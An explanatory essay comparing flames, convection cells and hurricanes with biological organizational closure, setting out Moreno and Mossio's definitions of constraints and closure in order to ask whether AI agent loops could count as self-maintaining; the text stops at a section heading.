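# Flames, Hurricanes, Organisms and AI Agent Loops: Dissipative Self-Maintenance and Organizational Closure

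## Two ways in which a thing can keep itself going

Dissipative self-maintenance and organizational closure are terms from theoretical biology and the philosophy of biology. Both apply to things that persist because of their own activity, unlike a stone, which persists because little happens to it. A candle flame is a common example of dissipative self-maintenance. Its heat melts and vaporises wax, which helps supply the flame with fuel. A bacterium is the usual example of organizational closure. Its enzymes (proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions) help build the cell membrane, the membrane holds the enzymes and their raw materials together, and other parts of the cell replace enzymes as they wear out.

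Two chatbots can keep a conversation going if a short program passes each one's reply to the other as the next message. After the opening message, nobody has to type anything, because each reply prompts another. The exchange continues until somebody stops the program, the account runs out of credit, or a limit in the software ends it.

The flame, the bacterium and the pair of chatbots all keep going partly because of what they do. On at least one serious theory, whether the pair of chatbots is more like the flame or the bacterium bears on whether it is an agent. The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio set out this theory in their book *Biological Autonomy* (2015). As Winning and Bechtel (2016) summarise it in *Review of Biological Autonomy*, an autonomous system needs parts that sustain one another, and it also needs agency, meaning that it acts on its surroundings to promote its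 own maintenance. On that definition, there has to be something for the action to maintain. Software engineers use "agent" far more loosely, for almost any program in which a language model takes actions, and their usage does not settle the philosophical question.

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017), Mossio and Bich, who helped develop the theory, judged closure beyond the living world highly unlikely. They also called it controversial whether even self-organising physical systems determine themselves in some simpler sense. They wrote before anyone ran language models in loops for days at a time, so their view is only a reasonable starting expectation. The chatbots may also resemble neither the flame nor the bacterium, since many processes repeat without maintaining themselves.

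### The basic vocabulary

A cup of coffee on a table cools to room temperature and then stops changing, because it has reached thermodynamic equilibrium with its surroundings. A pan of soup on a lit burner does not reach equilibrium, because heat keeps entering at the bottom and leaving at the top. The pan is thermodynamically open, meaning that energy (and some matter, as steam) passes through it, and a strong enough flow keeps it far from equilibrium.

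Such a flow can create order. *Order from disorder led to Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 1977) gives the best-known example. When a layer of liquid is heated from below, regularly spaced hexagonal cells appear in it at a certain temperature, and the liquid circulates inside them. The cells vanish when the heat is turned off. An ordered pattern that exists only while energy or matter flows through it is called a dissipative structure. Flames and hurricanes are also dissipative structures, but a salt crystal is not, because it stays ordered without any flow. Some dissipative structures affect the conditions they depend on. The circulating cells draw neighbouring molecules into their motion, which helps the circulation continue. *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems* (Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013) treats this as a minimal form of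 self-maintenance.

To explain what organisms have beyond this, the theory distinguishes processes from constraints. A process is a change in which something is transformed, consumed or produced, as when dough becomes bread. A constraint steers a process and stays unchanged by it over the time the process takes. A standard example, also used in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015), is a ball rolling down an inclined plane. The plane restricts where the ball can go, and the rolling doesn't change the plane. The rolling also doesn't produce or maintain the plane, so someone has to build it and replace it if it rots.

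Most constraints in physics and engineering come from outside the process they steer. Blood vessels, by contrast, depend on the oxygen supply they direct. They carry oxygen close to every cell in the body, which diffusion alone would do far too slowly, and the cells that need this oxygen include those of the vessel walls and of the heart that pumps the blood. Roughly, a set of constraints has organizational closure, or closure of constraints, when its members depend on one another in this way, each helping to produce or maintain another member of the set.

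A cycle is not enough for organizational closure. Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea in rivers. Each stage in this cycle turns into the next, so a cloud becomes rain rather than controlling how rain forms and remaining a cloud. The sun's heat and the shape of the land control the cycle, and Mossio and colleagues count both as external conditions that the cycle did not make. The example matters for software because a program that feeds its output back into its input can also be drawn as a circle of arrows, and we can't tell from the drawing alone whether the program is closer to the bacterium or to the weather.

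The word "closed" also misleads people, because organisms are closed in organization but open to energy. *Closure, causal* (Mossio, 2013) distinguishes organizational closure from material closure, which would be an inability to interact with the environment at all. A human body takes in food and air and gives off heat, but its heart supplies the lungs with blood, its lungs supply the heart with oxygen, and nobody outside the body has to maintain either organ. Closure concerns what maintains a system's parts, so a system can be closed even though energy and matter cross its boundary. An AI system's dependence on the electricity grid therefore does not by itself rule out closure, just as a bacterium's dependence on sugar does not.

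### Where the ideas come from

Historians of these ideas usually begin with Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which calls plants and animals "natural purposes", each "both cause and effect of itself". His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, was a tree, which produces the leaves that its trunk and roots need to grow and survive. The parts of a watch also serve the whole, but no wheel makes or repairs another. Kant sometimes claimed only that we must *regard* organisms in this way, but his modern successors mostly drop that reservation and treat circular dependence as something biologists can look for. Montévil and Mossio make a similar point about a computer, whose components do not disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart. That seems right about the hardware, but a conversation between two chatbots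 is an activity that runs on the hardware, and it ends when they stop exchanging messages, so the comparison with a flame is tempting.

The pairing of openness with closure came much later. By the middle of the twentieth century the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had described organisms as open systems, and in 1967 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget objected that openness alone does not explain why there is still a system there. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, reproduce the scheme with which Piaget filled the gap:

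(A × A′) → (B × B′) → (C × C′) → … → (Z × Z′) → (A × A′)

The plain letters are elements of the organism, and the primed letters are what those elements need from outside, such as food. Each step takes in something from the environment, and the sequence rebuilds the elements as it returns to its start. In the same period, the chemist Ilya Prigogine was in Brussels developing the theory of dissipative structures, for which he received the Nobel Prize in 1977. His work explained how order can arise in open systems, but it did not by itself distinguish a living cell from a convection cell.

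In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are defined by autopoiesis, or self-production. On this view, a living thing is a network of processes that produces its own components. Montévil and Mossio find this too vague. Maturana and Varela did not specify which constituents form the closed circle, or how the circle relates to the flow of energy, and without those details it is hard to say how a cell differs in principle from any other circular chain. Two later theorists supplied them. Robert Rosen argued in 1991 that an organism makes its own "efficient causes", the things that bring a change about, as distinct from the material that undergoes it. Stuart Kauffman added the thermodynamics. Constraints channel energy into useful work, and an organism uses some of that work to build constraints. Montévil and Mossio place their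 own account between these two, and Moreno and Mossio's *Biological Autonomy* develops it at book length. In Winning and Bechtel's summary, the main correction to Maturana and Varela is that they looked for closure among processes, whereas Moreno and Mossio find it among the constraints that harness those processes, while the processes themselves stay open to the environment.

Other notions of closure remain in use. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces a family of them, starting with the cybernetician Ross Ashby's "closure to information" in the 1950s, and notes that people often confuse organizational closure with feedback loops, recursive algorithms and dissipative structures. That warning is useful here because it is easy to confuse "the program's output comes back as its input" with "the program produces itself". The paper also defends a much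 stronger thesis, that no purely algorithmic description can fully capture organizational closure. If this is right, software faces a serious obstacle from the outset. But the argument depends on the paper's own interpretation of the Church–Turing thesis, a principle about what step-by-step procedures can compute. Moreno and Mossio's criterion doesn't need that premise, since one can apply it by listing the constraints in a particular system and checking which of them maintain which.

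### How an agent loop works

To apply that criterion to AI, we need to know what the parts are. The central part is a language model, a program that takes in text and uses its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) to produce a continuation. A call to the model doesn't change the weights, so an earlier exchange can affect a later call only if it is included in the text supplied with that call.

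A chatbot appears to remember a conversation because the software around it sends the whole conversation to the model again at every turn. The context window limits how much text the model can read in one call. In many current models it could hold several novels, but a long-running system can still fill it. The software then has to drop older material or replace it with a summary, which the model itself often writes in a separate call.

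The surrounding software, called the harness, builds the input for each call, runs tools and determines whether to call the model again. A tool is any function the harness makes available, such as a web search, a command line or a program that edits files. The model can use a tool only by producing text in an agreed format that names the tool and what to do with it. The harness then reads that text and runs the tool.

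An agent loop is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and feeds the results of each call into the next. Suppose someone wants an agent to repair software that fails a test. The harness, which is the code that calls the model and carries out its tool calls, sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model outputs a command to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the error message to the accumulated text and calls the model again with all of it. This time the model outputs a change to a file. The harness makes the change and calls the model again, the model outputs another command to run the tests, and so on. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on calls, time or money. The accumulated text grows at every step, but the model's weights and the harness ordinarily stay the same.

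An agent can continue beyond a single session if it has a stored memory file and a scheduled restart. The agent writes notes to the file, and the harness puts them into the input of a later run. An ordinary timer, like one that starts a nightly backup, can trigger the restart. For example, an agent might work for an hour, record what remains to be done and stop. At six the next morning, the timer starts the harness, which loads the notes, and the agent resumes the work. Between the two sessions, no part of the agent is running, and only the notes on disk and an entry in the timer's settings carry over.

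Several arrangements allow loops of this sort to continue without fresh human input. In a conversation loop, two or more models receive one another's output as input, so each message prompts the next. In a retry cycle, the harness responds to a failed attempt by calling the model again with the error in its input, and the new attempt may fail and set off another. A persistent swarm is a group of AI agents that runs for days or weeks, with stored memory and scheduled restarts. Its members may hand one another tasks, write to shared files or start further agents.

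## How flames, convection cells and hurricanes sustain themselves

Whether any of these software loops resembles a flame depends on what a flame does to stay alight. Convection cells and hurricanes do similar things by quite different means. Comparing all three helps separate what the structure contributes from what its surroundings supply.

### The candle flame

A match starts a candle by melting the wax near the wick. According to NSTA, the American association of science teachers, the liquid wax then climbs the wick by capillary action, the same effect that draws water up a paper towel. Near the top it gets hot enough to vaporise, and the vapour reacts with oxygen to produce water vapour, carbon dioxide, light and heat. Some of the heat melts more wax. Some warms the gas around the flame, and as this gas rises, fresh air flows in at the base to replace it.

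When a match lights a candle, the flame is large at first but soon shrinks for lack of fuel, and it recovers only when it has melted a layer of wax (Europhysics News, 2011). Burning wax releases much more heat than is needed to melt and vaporise it, so the flame can lose most of its heat to the room and still melt and vaporise the wax it will burn next.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard made the candle a standard example of self-maintenance. In his 2000 paper *Autonomy, Function, and Representation*, which Mossio and Bich quote, he wrote that the flame keeps its temperature above the point at which wax vapour burns, vaporises wax into fuel, and sets up the convection that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. Bickhard's *The Interactivist Model* contrasts the flame, which helps provide the supply it needs, with two other things that last. An atom needs no outside supply and can be sealed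 off without harm. A vat of reacting chemicals may need a constant supply, but if pumps provide all of it, the reaction contributes nothing to its own upkeep.

Bickhard's description of the convection assumes normal gravity, because hot gas needs gravity to rise. NASA tested this on the space shuttle in the late 1990s, and the National Candle Association's *The Science Behind the Flame* reports that the candle flames were spherical, with no rising current. Science World, a Canadian science museum, adds that such flames are mostly blue. Oxygen can still reach them by diffusion, which is much slower. The current of fresh air therefore depends on both the flame's heat and the Earth's gravity, which the flame does not influence.

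The flame does affect the wick. Only the tip gets enough oxygen to burn, so the flame trims the wick as the candle gets shorter, and the exposed length stays about the same. But the flame doesn't make the wick, which a manufacturer braided from cotton. A loose braid draws up fuel well but exposes more of it to oxygen and creates hot spots, according to inChemistry's *Shining a Light on Candles*, while a thin wick in a beeswax candle can clog. How fast fuel reaches the flame therefore depends partly on the flame's heat and partly on how the wick was made.

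A candle flame also has no way to sustain itself other than burning. Bickhard's *Function, Anticipation, Representation* gives three ways it can go out: the wax runs out, somebody douses it with water, or something draws heat away faster than burning can replace it. Bickhard reserves a stronger term, recursive self-maintenance, for systems that can switch to a different activity when conditions change.

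### Convection cells in a heated liquid

Convection cells allow a more exact treatment because an experimenter can control nearly everything around them. The usual set-up is a thin layer of liquid between two horizontal plates, with the lower plate warmer than the upper one. When the difference in temperature is small, the liquid stays still and heat passes through it by conduction alone. Above a certain difference, the liquid begins to circulate, often in long parallel rolls. (Hexagonal cells usually come from thin layers with an open surface, where surface tension does most of the driving. A lid removes that effect and leaves only buoyancy.)

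To see why there is a threshold, consider a small blob of warm liquid that happens to drift upwards. The liquid around it is now cooler and denser, so the blob tends to keep rising. Two things work against this. Viscosity slows the blob down, and the blob loses heat to its neighbours, which removes the difference in density that was lifting it. The Rayleigh number, named after the physicist Lord Rayleigh, compares the driving effect with the two damping effects:

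Ra = g α ΔT L³ / (ν κ)

Here g is gravitational acceleration, α is how much the liquid expands per degree of warming, ΔT is the temperature difference between the plates, and L is the depth of the layer. In the denominator, ν measures the liquid's viscosity and κ measures how fast heat spreads through it. Drag and heat loss stop every blob of liquid that starts to move when the number is low, but if it is high enough, blobs rise faster than they lose their heat and the motion grows.

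For a layer between two rigid plates, the critical value is about 1,708. A layer of water 5 millimetres deep at room temperature reaches it when the bottom is roughly one degree Celsius warmer than the top. The formula uses the cube of the depth, so a layer twice as deep needs a difference of only about an eighth of a degree. The critical value also depends on the boundaries. The University of Alberta's *Convective Rolls* gives a theoretical figure of about 1,101 for a liquid with a free upper surface. It also gives an experimental result from 1958 of 1,700 ± 51, which agrees well with the prediction for rigid plates.

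Once the liquid is circulating, each roll carries warm liquid up on one side and cool liquid down on the other. This temperature difference between the two sides keeps the roll turning, and without the motion conduction would soon even it out, so the circulation helps to sustain itself. However, the experimenter chooses the liquid and the depth of the layer and keeps the plates at their set temperatures. The rolls do nothing to maintain the temperature difference between the plates. If anything, they tend to reduce it, because a circulating liquid carries heat from the hot plate to the cold one faster than a still liquid does, and the heater has to supply more heat to compensate. A flame does more to sustain itself, since it turns solid wax into something that can burn.

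### The hurricane as a heat engine

A hurricane gets its energy from the sea through evaporation. The air just above the water is not saturated with moisture, so water evaporates into it and carries heat from the sea into the air as water vapour. This does not require the sea to be much hotter than the air. In the tropics, the two usually differ by less than one degree, as Emanuel (1991) explains in *The Theory of Hurricanes*.

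Wind speeds this up. Course notes from Harvard put the relation in a simple form, in which the heat that the storm takes in is proportional to

V × q* × (1 − RH)

where V is the wind speed at the surface, q* is the most moisture that air at the sea's temperature can hold, and RH is the relative humidity. If the air is already saturated, RH equals 1 and the storm gains nothing, however hard the wind blows. If the humidity is 75 per cent, which is the figure Emanuel uses for undisturbed tropical air, there is room for another quarter of the maximum, and doubling the wind doubles the rate at which the storm collects heat. More heat strengthens the wind, and stronger wind collects more heat.

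Emanuel treats the mature storm as a Carnot engine, an idealised machine that takes in heat at a high temperature, gives some of it up at a low temperature and turns the rest into motion. The cycle has four stages:

1. Air spirals inwards over the sea at a nearly constant temperature, picking up moisture and spinning faster as it nears the centre.
2. It turns upwards in the eyewall, the ring of tall cloud around the calm eye, and expands and cools as it climbs.
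3. Near the top of the storm, about 15 kilometres up, it flows outwards and loses heat to space as infrared radiation.
4. Far from the centre it sinks, and the growing pressure warms it again.

Real storms don't complete the last two stages so neatly, because the air that flows out at the top mixes into other weather. The idealisation is still useful, because Carnot's theorem sets a limit on how much of the heat such an engine can turn into motion. The limit depends only on two temperatures, that of the sea (Ts) and that of the air flowing out at the top (To), both measured from absolute zero. With a sea at 300 kelvin (27 °C) and outflow at 200 kelvin (−73 °C), it comes to

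(Ts − To) / Ts = (300 − 200) / 300 = 1/3

So for every three units of heat the storm takes from the sea, at most one can become wind, and at least two leave at the top. The cold upper atmosphere matters as much as the warm ocean, since the efficiency would be zero if both were at the same temperature. The figure of one third is somewhat too high. Emanuel and Rousseau-Rizzi (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'An Evaluation of Hurricane Superintensity'"*, agreed with critics that earlier work on this cycle had left out the energy spent on lifting water and the energy of motion lost in the outflow.

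A hurricane gets its energy from the sea. People often say that condensation drives the storm, because water vapour releases heat when it turns into cloud and rain, but condensation is a process inside the storm, not its energy supply. Emanuel compares the claim to saying that a lift goes up because its counterweight comes down. The energy sums work out, but the counterweight is part of the lift, and a separate motor drives it.

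A feedback in which wind produces more wind might seem to have no upper limit. Friction provides one. Emanuel (2006), in *Hurricanes*, works out the balance in a few lines. Heat from the sea enters at a rate proportional to vE, where v is the wind speed and E measures how far the ocean and the air are from equilibrium. Friction at the surface uses up the wind's energy at a rate proportional to v³, and that energy turns into heat, which goes back into the engine. In a steady storm, the engine's output equals its losses. With an efficiency of one third, and units that let us drop the constants,

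(1/3) × (vE + v³) = v³, which gives v² = E/2

In general, v² = E × (Ts − To)/To. The denominator is the outflow temperature, rather than the sea temperature as in the Carnot efficiency, because the heat from friction is recycled. If that heat escaped, v² would be E/3, so by this arithmetic the recycling makes the wind about 22 per cent faster.

The same balance explains why a mature storm tends to return to its former strength after a small disturbance. Suppose something slows the wind by 10 per cent. The heat coming from the sea also falls by 10 per cent, but friction falls by 27 per cent, because it depends on the cube of the speed. The engine now produces more than friction uses up, and the wind picks up again. If the wind rises above its steady value, friction outgrows the supply and slows it down. (Emanuel's 1991 paper notes an exception in theory. Over a sufficiently hot sea the equations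 have no steady solution at all, and the storm simply keeps strengthening.)

### Why storms need a start and why they die over land

Only about 80 tropical cyclones form each year, although most of the tropical ocean could power one. Forecasters have long known that these storms grow only out of existing weather disturbances, such as the waves in the air flow that drift out over the Atlantic from Africa. The arithmetic above leaves out this requirement, so on its own it predicts that any breeze over a warm sea should grow into a hurricane.

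Emanuel tested this with a simplified computer model. A starting whirl with a strength of 0.22 on the model's scale (about 13 metres per second under typical conditions) weakened at first and then grew into an intense storm. An otherwise identical whirl with a strength of 0.05 (about 3 metres per second) never grew. When Emanuel removed the shallow, rainless clouds from the model, even small whirls could develop.

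The explanation for why hurricanes need a starting disturbance is that the air a few kilometres above a tropical sea is dry. Early on, much of the water that condenses in the clouds evaporates again in this dry air, causing downdraughts that bring dry air to the surface faster than the sea can moisten it. A weak whirl fades under these conditions, but a stronger one may last until its clouds have moistened the air above. The downdraughts then no longer cancel the supply of moisture from the sea, and wind and evaporation begin to strengthen each other. As of 1991, nobody had tested this explanation systematically in real storms, but hurricanes would still need a starting disturbance even if some of its details were wrong.

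According to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, hurricanes weaken over land because they lose their supply of heat and moisture. The rougher ground also adds friction. NOAA cites an early simulation in which a hurricane could even strengthen while crossing a swamp wet enough to keep evaporation unchanged, though a later, more realistic study suggested the opposite. On ordinary land, sustained winds fall by about half in the first 24 hours, according to *Hurricane Decay* from Hurricanes: Science and Society. Storms can also die at sea. The Government of Canada's *When tropical cyclones die* lists cold water and strong wind shear as causes, the latter being a change in wind with height that disrupts the storm's circulation.

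A hurricane's winds speed up evaporation, but they also stir up cold water from below, which can help weaken the storm. Emanuel reports that this has cooled the sea surface by as much as 5 °C, while about 2.5 °C is enough to reverse the flow of heat. This cooling may be one reason so few storms reach the maximum strength the theory allows.

The table sets out how the work divides in each case.

| Structure | What its activity contributes | What the surroundings supply |
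|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Heat that melts and vaporises wax and keeps the vapour burning; a current of rising gas that draws in air | Wax, wick, oxygen, gravity and the first match |
| Convection cells | Circulation that keeps warm and cool liquid side by side, which drives the circulation | Hot and cold plates, the liquid, its depth and gravity |
| Hurricane | Wind that speeds up evaporation; frictional heat; clouds that moisten the air above | Warm ocean, cold upper atmosphere, the Earth's rotation and a starting disturbance |

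### Why the water cycle is different

A hurricane is also a small part of the water cycle, since it evaporates seawater and drops it as rain. But for the cycle as a whole, the middle column of the table would be almost empty. The water cycle is therefore a cycle of transformations, in which each stage supplies the material for the next but none makes the slopes that the water runs down.

One objection is that rivers do shape the land, by cutting valleys and moving their own beds. Mossio and Bich accept this but reply that the water cycle does not depend on it. If rivers flowed over rock too hard to wear away, rain would still fall and water would still run to the sea.

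The same test applies to the other three. If a flame's heat did not reach the wax, the flame would go out within moments. If wind made no difference to evaporation, Emanuel's feedback would disappear and a whirl over the sea could not grow into a hurricane. The result is less clear for convection cells. Without circulation, temperature differences inside the liquid would even out, but the plates would stay at the temperatures the experimenter set, and the rolls would soon form again. Of the three, convection cells come closest to the water cycle on this test. It is disputed whether even flames and hurricanes constrain themselves.

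### What the three structures have in common

All three have a threshold, but it works in two different ways. Above the critical Rayleigh number, a layer of liquid cannot stay at rest, because the slightest random motion grows. For candles and hurricanes, the same surroundings allow both an active and an inactive state, and switching between them takes a large enough disturbance. An unlit candle can stand for years in a room full of oxygen, and the air over a warm sea can go for weeks without producing a hurricane.

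After that push, the trigger is no longer needed. A candle stays lit when the match is taken away, which is some evidence that the flame now supplies the heat that the match first provided. Persistence alone does not prove this, because a heavy flywheel also keeps turning after someone lets go. The flywheel slowly loses the energy that the person gave it, whereas the flame releases new energy from new fuel.

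They also recover from small disturbances. A flame that flickers in a draught returns to its old shape, much as the hurricane's wind returns to its steady speed. A state or pattern that a system tends toward from many starting points is called an attractor. Attractors are common and don't by themselves indicate self-maintenance, since a nudged marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom.

Unlike the marble, all three structures collapse when the supply stops, and the flame and the hurricane use up some of that supply themselves. How quickly they collapse depends on how much they have in reserve. A hurricane carries moisture inland, and Scientific American's *As the Oceans Warm, Hurricanes Stay Stronger Longer* reports that this reserve seems to be growing. In the late 1960s a typical storm lost about 75 per cent of its strength in its first day over North America, and storms now lose about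 half. In simulations that National Geographic (2020) describes, storms that had crossed warmer water carried more moisture over land and took longer to decay. For a day or so, then, a hurricane cut off from the ocean can look like one that is still sustaining itself, except that its wind speed is falling.

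## What closure of constraints means, and how to check for it

An exact definition of closure has to state which things must depend on one another, and how. Mutual dependence among parts is not enough, because even the water cycle has that: rain depends on clouds, clouds depend on vapour from the sea, and the sea depends on rain. Brown and Vittadello (2024), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, call this looser kind of circle "closure of processes", and they find it in candles, tornadoes and convection cells too. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, make a similar point about the thermostat, whose workings anyone can draw as a loop. Robert Rosen and Stuart Kauffman each worked out part of the exact definition.

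### What Rosen and Kauffman supplied

Rosen represented a process as an arrow, f: A → B. In a cell, A might be a sugar, B the smaller molecules it breaks into, and f the enzyme that catalyzes the reaction. Rosen called A the material cause of B, and f its efficient cause. The reaction uses up the sugar but not the enzyme. The enzyme must also be produced, however, so it needs an efficient cause of its own, which needs one in turn. Tracing these causes for a machine leads to something outside it, such as a factory, but Rosen argued that an organism itself produces every efficient cause it needs. He called this closure to efficient causation, and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it has this property. His models are known as (M,R)-systems, for metabolism and repair, where "repair" means replacing the components that carry out the metabolism.

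The water cycle fails Rosen's test because no stage of it makes the sunshine and slopes that correspond to f. Real cells are harder to judge because Rosen did not explain how to recognise an efficient cause. Montévil and Mossio therefore find his account too abstract to guide experiments.

Kauffman used engines to explain the role of constraints. Steam from an open pan spreads in all directions, but steam in a cylinder does useful work by driving a piston, only because the cylinder restricts where it can go. However, a factory built the cylinder, and the engine's work does not renew it. Kauffman also described a work-constraint cycle. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) summarises this as a cycle in which constraints channel energy into work, and that work regenerates the same constraints. For example, a cell uses energy to make the membrane proteins that let food in, and the food supplies the energy.

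Montévil and Mossio combine Rosen's idea that closure holds among the things that bring changes about with Kauffman's idea that these things are physical constraints on a flow of energy and matter. They then build up to closure in four definitions.

### When something counts as a constraint

Take a process A → B that happens at a time scale τ (the Greek letter tau). Something, C, is a constraint on that process if it meets two conditions:

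- **Condition I:** at scale τ, the process turns out differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
- **Condition II:** at the same scale τ, the process leaves unchanged those aspects of C that make the difference.

The original wording is in terms of symmetry, which in physics means that something stays the same through a change. The process with C and without C is "not symmetric" with respect to B, and the relevant aspects of C have a "temporal symmetry" while the process runs.

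Blood vessels meet both conditions because they change how oxygen reaches the cells and keep their shape while doing so. According to *Closure of constraints and the individuation of causal systems in biology* (El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite, 2025), human blood goes round the body about three times a minute, so the vessels need to hold their shape for about twenty seconds. The body also grows new vessels and alters old ones, but too slowly to matter during a single circuit.

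An enzyme shows why the definition has to include a time scale. It speeds up a reaction, which satisfies condition I. During the reaction it binds to the molecule it acts on and may gain or lose electrons, so it changes at a very short time scale. By the end it has detached and returned to its original state, though over a long time it decays. The enzyme therefore counts as a constraint at the scale of one complete reaction, which can be much shorter than the period over which such reactions continue. A bacterium may digest lactose for days, but the relevant scale is the time it takes to digest a given quantity.

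Montévil and Mossio distinguish the heart's architecture, which is a constraint, from the chemical energy stored in its muscle cells, which is part of the process. The architecture includes the muscle fibres, the chambers and the tissue that conducts electrical signals. It directs the energy into moving blood and is nearly unchanged after the beat, whereas each beat uses up some of the energy. This distinction is their reply to the objection that the heart can't be a constraint because it gives energy to the blood, and a constraint is not supposed to transfer anything.

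### From dependence to closure

Constraints wear out, and something has to replace or repair them. Suppose C₁ is a constraint at scale τ₁, and a process, A₂ → C₁, produces it at scale τ₂. If C₂ constrains this process, and without C₂, C₁ would lack features it needs to act as a constraint, then C₁ depends on C₂. Montévil and Mossio also call C₂ "generative" for C₁.

Enzymes depend on other constraints in this way. A cell makes them with ribosomes, molecular machines that assemble proteins according to instructions in a strand of messenger RNA (mRNA). Assembling one protein uses up neither the ribosome nor the mRNA, so both are constraints on the making of the enzyme.

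One constraint depends on another when the other helps build or repair it. This is different from one process supplying the next. A mill turns wheat into flour, and an oven turns flour into bread. Baking depends on milling, but the oven does not depend on the mill, because the mill does nothing to build or repair it. Like milling, each stage of the water cycle only supplies the next.

The third definition separates direct from indirect dependence. C₁ depends directly on C₂ if, for at least one relevant aspect of C₁, the process that C₂ constrains is the last step in producing or maintaining it. In animal and plant cells, many proteins take their final shape in a compartment called the endoplasmic reticulum, where other proteins act on them. The shape of an enzyme made this way depends directly on those other proteins and only indirectly on the mRNA, while the number of enzyme molecules depends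 directly on the mRNA. Montévil and Mossio admit that they give no theoretical justification for emphasizing directness. They do so because an organism's parts seem to need to control one another closely, and a long chain of intermediate steps would be too loose for that.

Closure itself is the fourth definition. A set of constraints has overall closure if every member

1. depends directly on at least one other member, and
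2. has at least one other member that depends on it, directly or indirectly.

Strict closure adds a third requirement, that the set cannot be split into two closed sets. Montévil and Mossio mean strict closure when they write "closure" without qualification.

They illustrate the definition with five constraints, C₁ to C₅. Three of them form a ring, in which each arrow means "helps to produce":

C₂ → C₄ → C₃ → C₂

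C₁ depends on another constraint in the diagram but is not generative for any. C₅ is generative, but nothing in the diagram helps to produce it. Only C₂, C₃ and C₄ are both dependent and generative, so only they are closed.

A simple way to find a closed set in a larger diagram is to cross out every constraint that fails either of the first two conditions, and repeat until no more can be removed. Repeating is necessary because each deletion may leave another constraint with nothing to depend on. If nothing is left, there was no closure. In the five-constraint diagram, the first round removes C₁ and C₅, and the other three remain however many times the step is repeated. The first round removes both the mill and the oven, so they do not form a closed set.

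The requirement about splitting is meant to stop two independent systems from passing as one, but taken literally it excludes too much. Suppose, to simplify, that the heart and lungs maintain each other, the liver and kidneys maintain each other, and each pair also maintains the other pair. The four organs then split into two pairs that each satisfy the first two conditions, and the body fails the requirement. Montévil and Mossio clearly don't want that result, so the requirement makes sense only if it concerns splits that leave no direct mutual dependence between the halves.

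Brown and Vittadello use a stronger version, in which a strictly closed system contains no smaller closed system. They prove that only a single ring qualifies. A whole mammal would not qualify, because parts such as cell membranes and blood vessels each support many others and so belong to many rings. Their version is useful for finding the basic loops in a diagram, but not for testing whether the whole is one system.

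### Why closure needs both slow and fast dependence

The members of a closed set cannot all work at the same pace. In the diagram, C₃ acts at scale τ₃, while its production happens at τ₄, the scale at which C₄ acts. These two scales must differ, since C₃ has to stay the same at the first and is still being made or repaired at the second. The same holds for the other two members. If we subtract the time scale of each constraint's production from the time scale of its action, and add up the results around the ring, we get

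(τ₃ − τ₄) + (τ₄ − τ₂) + (τ₂ − τ₃) = 0

The terms cancel whatever the values are, and none of them is zero, so at least one must be positive and at least one negative. Similarly, anyone who walks through hilly country and returns to the starting point must have gone both uphill and downhill.

A negative term means that a constraint acts faster than the process that produces it. Montévil and Mossio call this slow dependence. It is the easier case to understand, because a constraint that wears out slowly changes little while a fast process runs. A positive term means fast dependence, where the constraint acts over a longer time than its production takes. For example, cells make the enzyme alkaline phosphatase in the same way as other proteins, but it steers the hardening of bone, which is much slower. The cells have to keep producing the enzyme steadily so that the supply stays roughly constant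 as individual molecules are replaced.

A snapshot therefore cannot show closure. To describe closure in an adult mammal, a biologist would have to cover everything from nerve signals that last a fraction of a second to the upkeep of bone over a large part of the animal's life, and treat all those dependences as one network. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) formulates closure more compactly as 𝒜(φ) = φ, where φ is a state of the system and 𝒜 stands for the operations that act on it. The equation describes a state that those operations regenerate. To write it this way, the paper first freezes the operations at one value of their own time.

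### What belongs inside

A closed system still depends on its surroundings for energy and matter, as a bacterium depends on sugar, and also for some constraints. C₅ is one of these outside constraints, since it helps to maintain something in the diagram but doesn't depend on the other constraints. Closure covers only the constraints that both depend on the set and contribute to it.

The boundary drawn this way can differ from the one we would draw by eye. El-Hani and colleagues apply this approach to savannah fires. In some places, the plants have traits that make them burn easily, which affects how often fires occur, and the fires enable regrowth. Fire is then part of the ecosystem. Where nothing in the ecosystem controls the fire, it remains an outside influence, however much it changes the landscape. By the same reasoning, a gut bacterium may not be part of its host as a biological system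 if it only benefits from the body or only contributes to it.

Montévil and Mossio use a group of people to show how mutual dependence can fall short of strict closure. Some members hunt, others cook, and everyone needs both. But the hunters' catch doesn't maintain anybody's body until it goes through further processes, such as cooking, so the dependence on hunting is presumably indirect. The group as a whole can still have overall closure because each person's organs depend directly on one another. It fails the strict test because it divides into people who are each closed on their own. Montévil and Mossio offer this as a supposition and say that settling the question would require a more detailed description of the group.

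The heart and lungs depend on each other, so they could seem to have closure by themselves. Montévil and Mossio rule this out by reserving the term "closure" for the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description, which here is the whole organism.

Under this rule, when two organisms depend directly on each other, as in some forms of symbiosis, the largest closed set is the pair, and neither organism seems to count separately. Montévil and Mossio address this problem with a measure that comes in degrees, the "tendency to closure". As a small volume inside one of two symbiotic cells expands, the number of dependences it contains rises quickly until the volume takes in the whole cell, levels off, and rises again when it reaches the second cell. The boundaries are where the count stops rising. Montévil and Mossio describe this treatment as preliminary.

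They treat the cells of a multicellular body differently. One cell in the wall of a blood vessel makes almost no difference to blood flow, so it fails condition I. The constraint is the vessel wall, which takes many cells to form. So each cell can have its own closure inside the body's closure without being one of the constraints that make up the body's closure.

### Checking a real system

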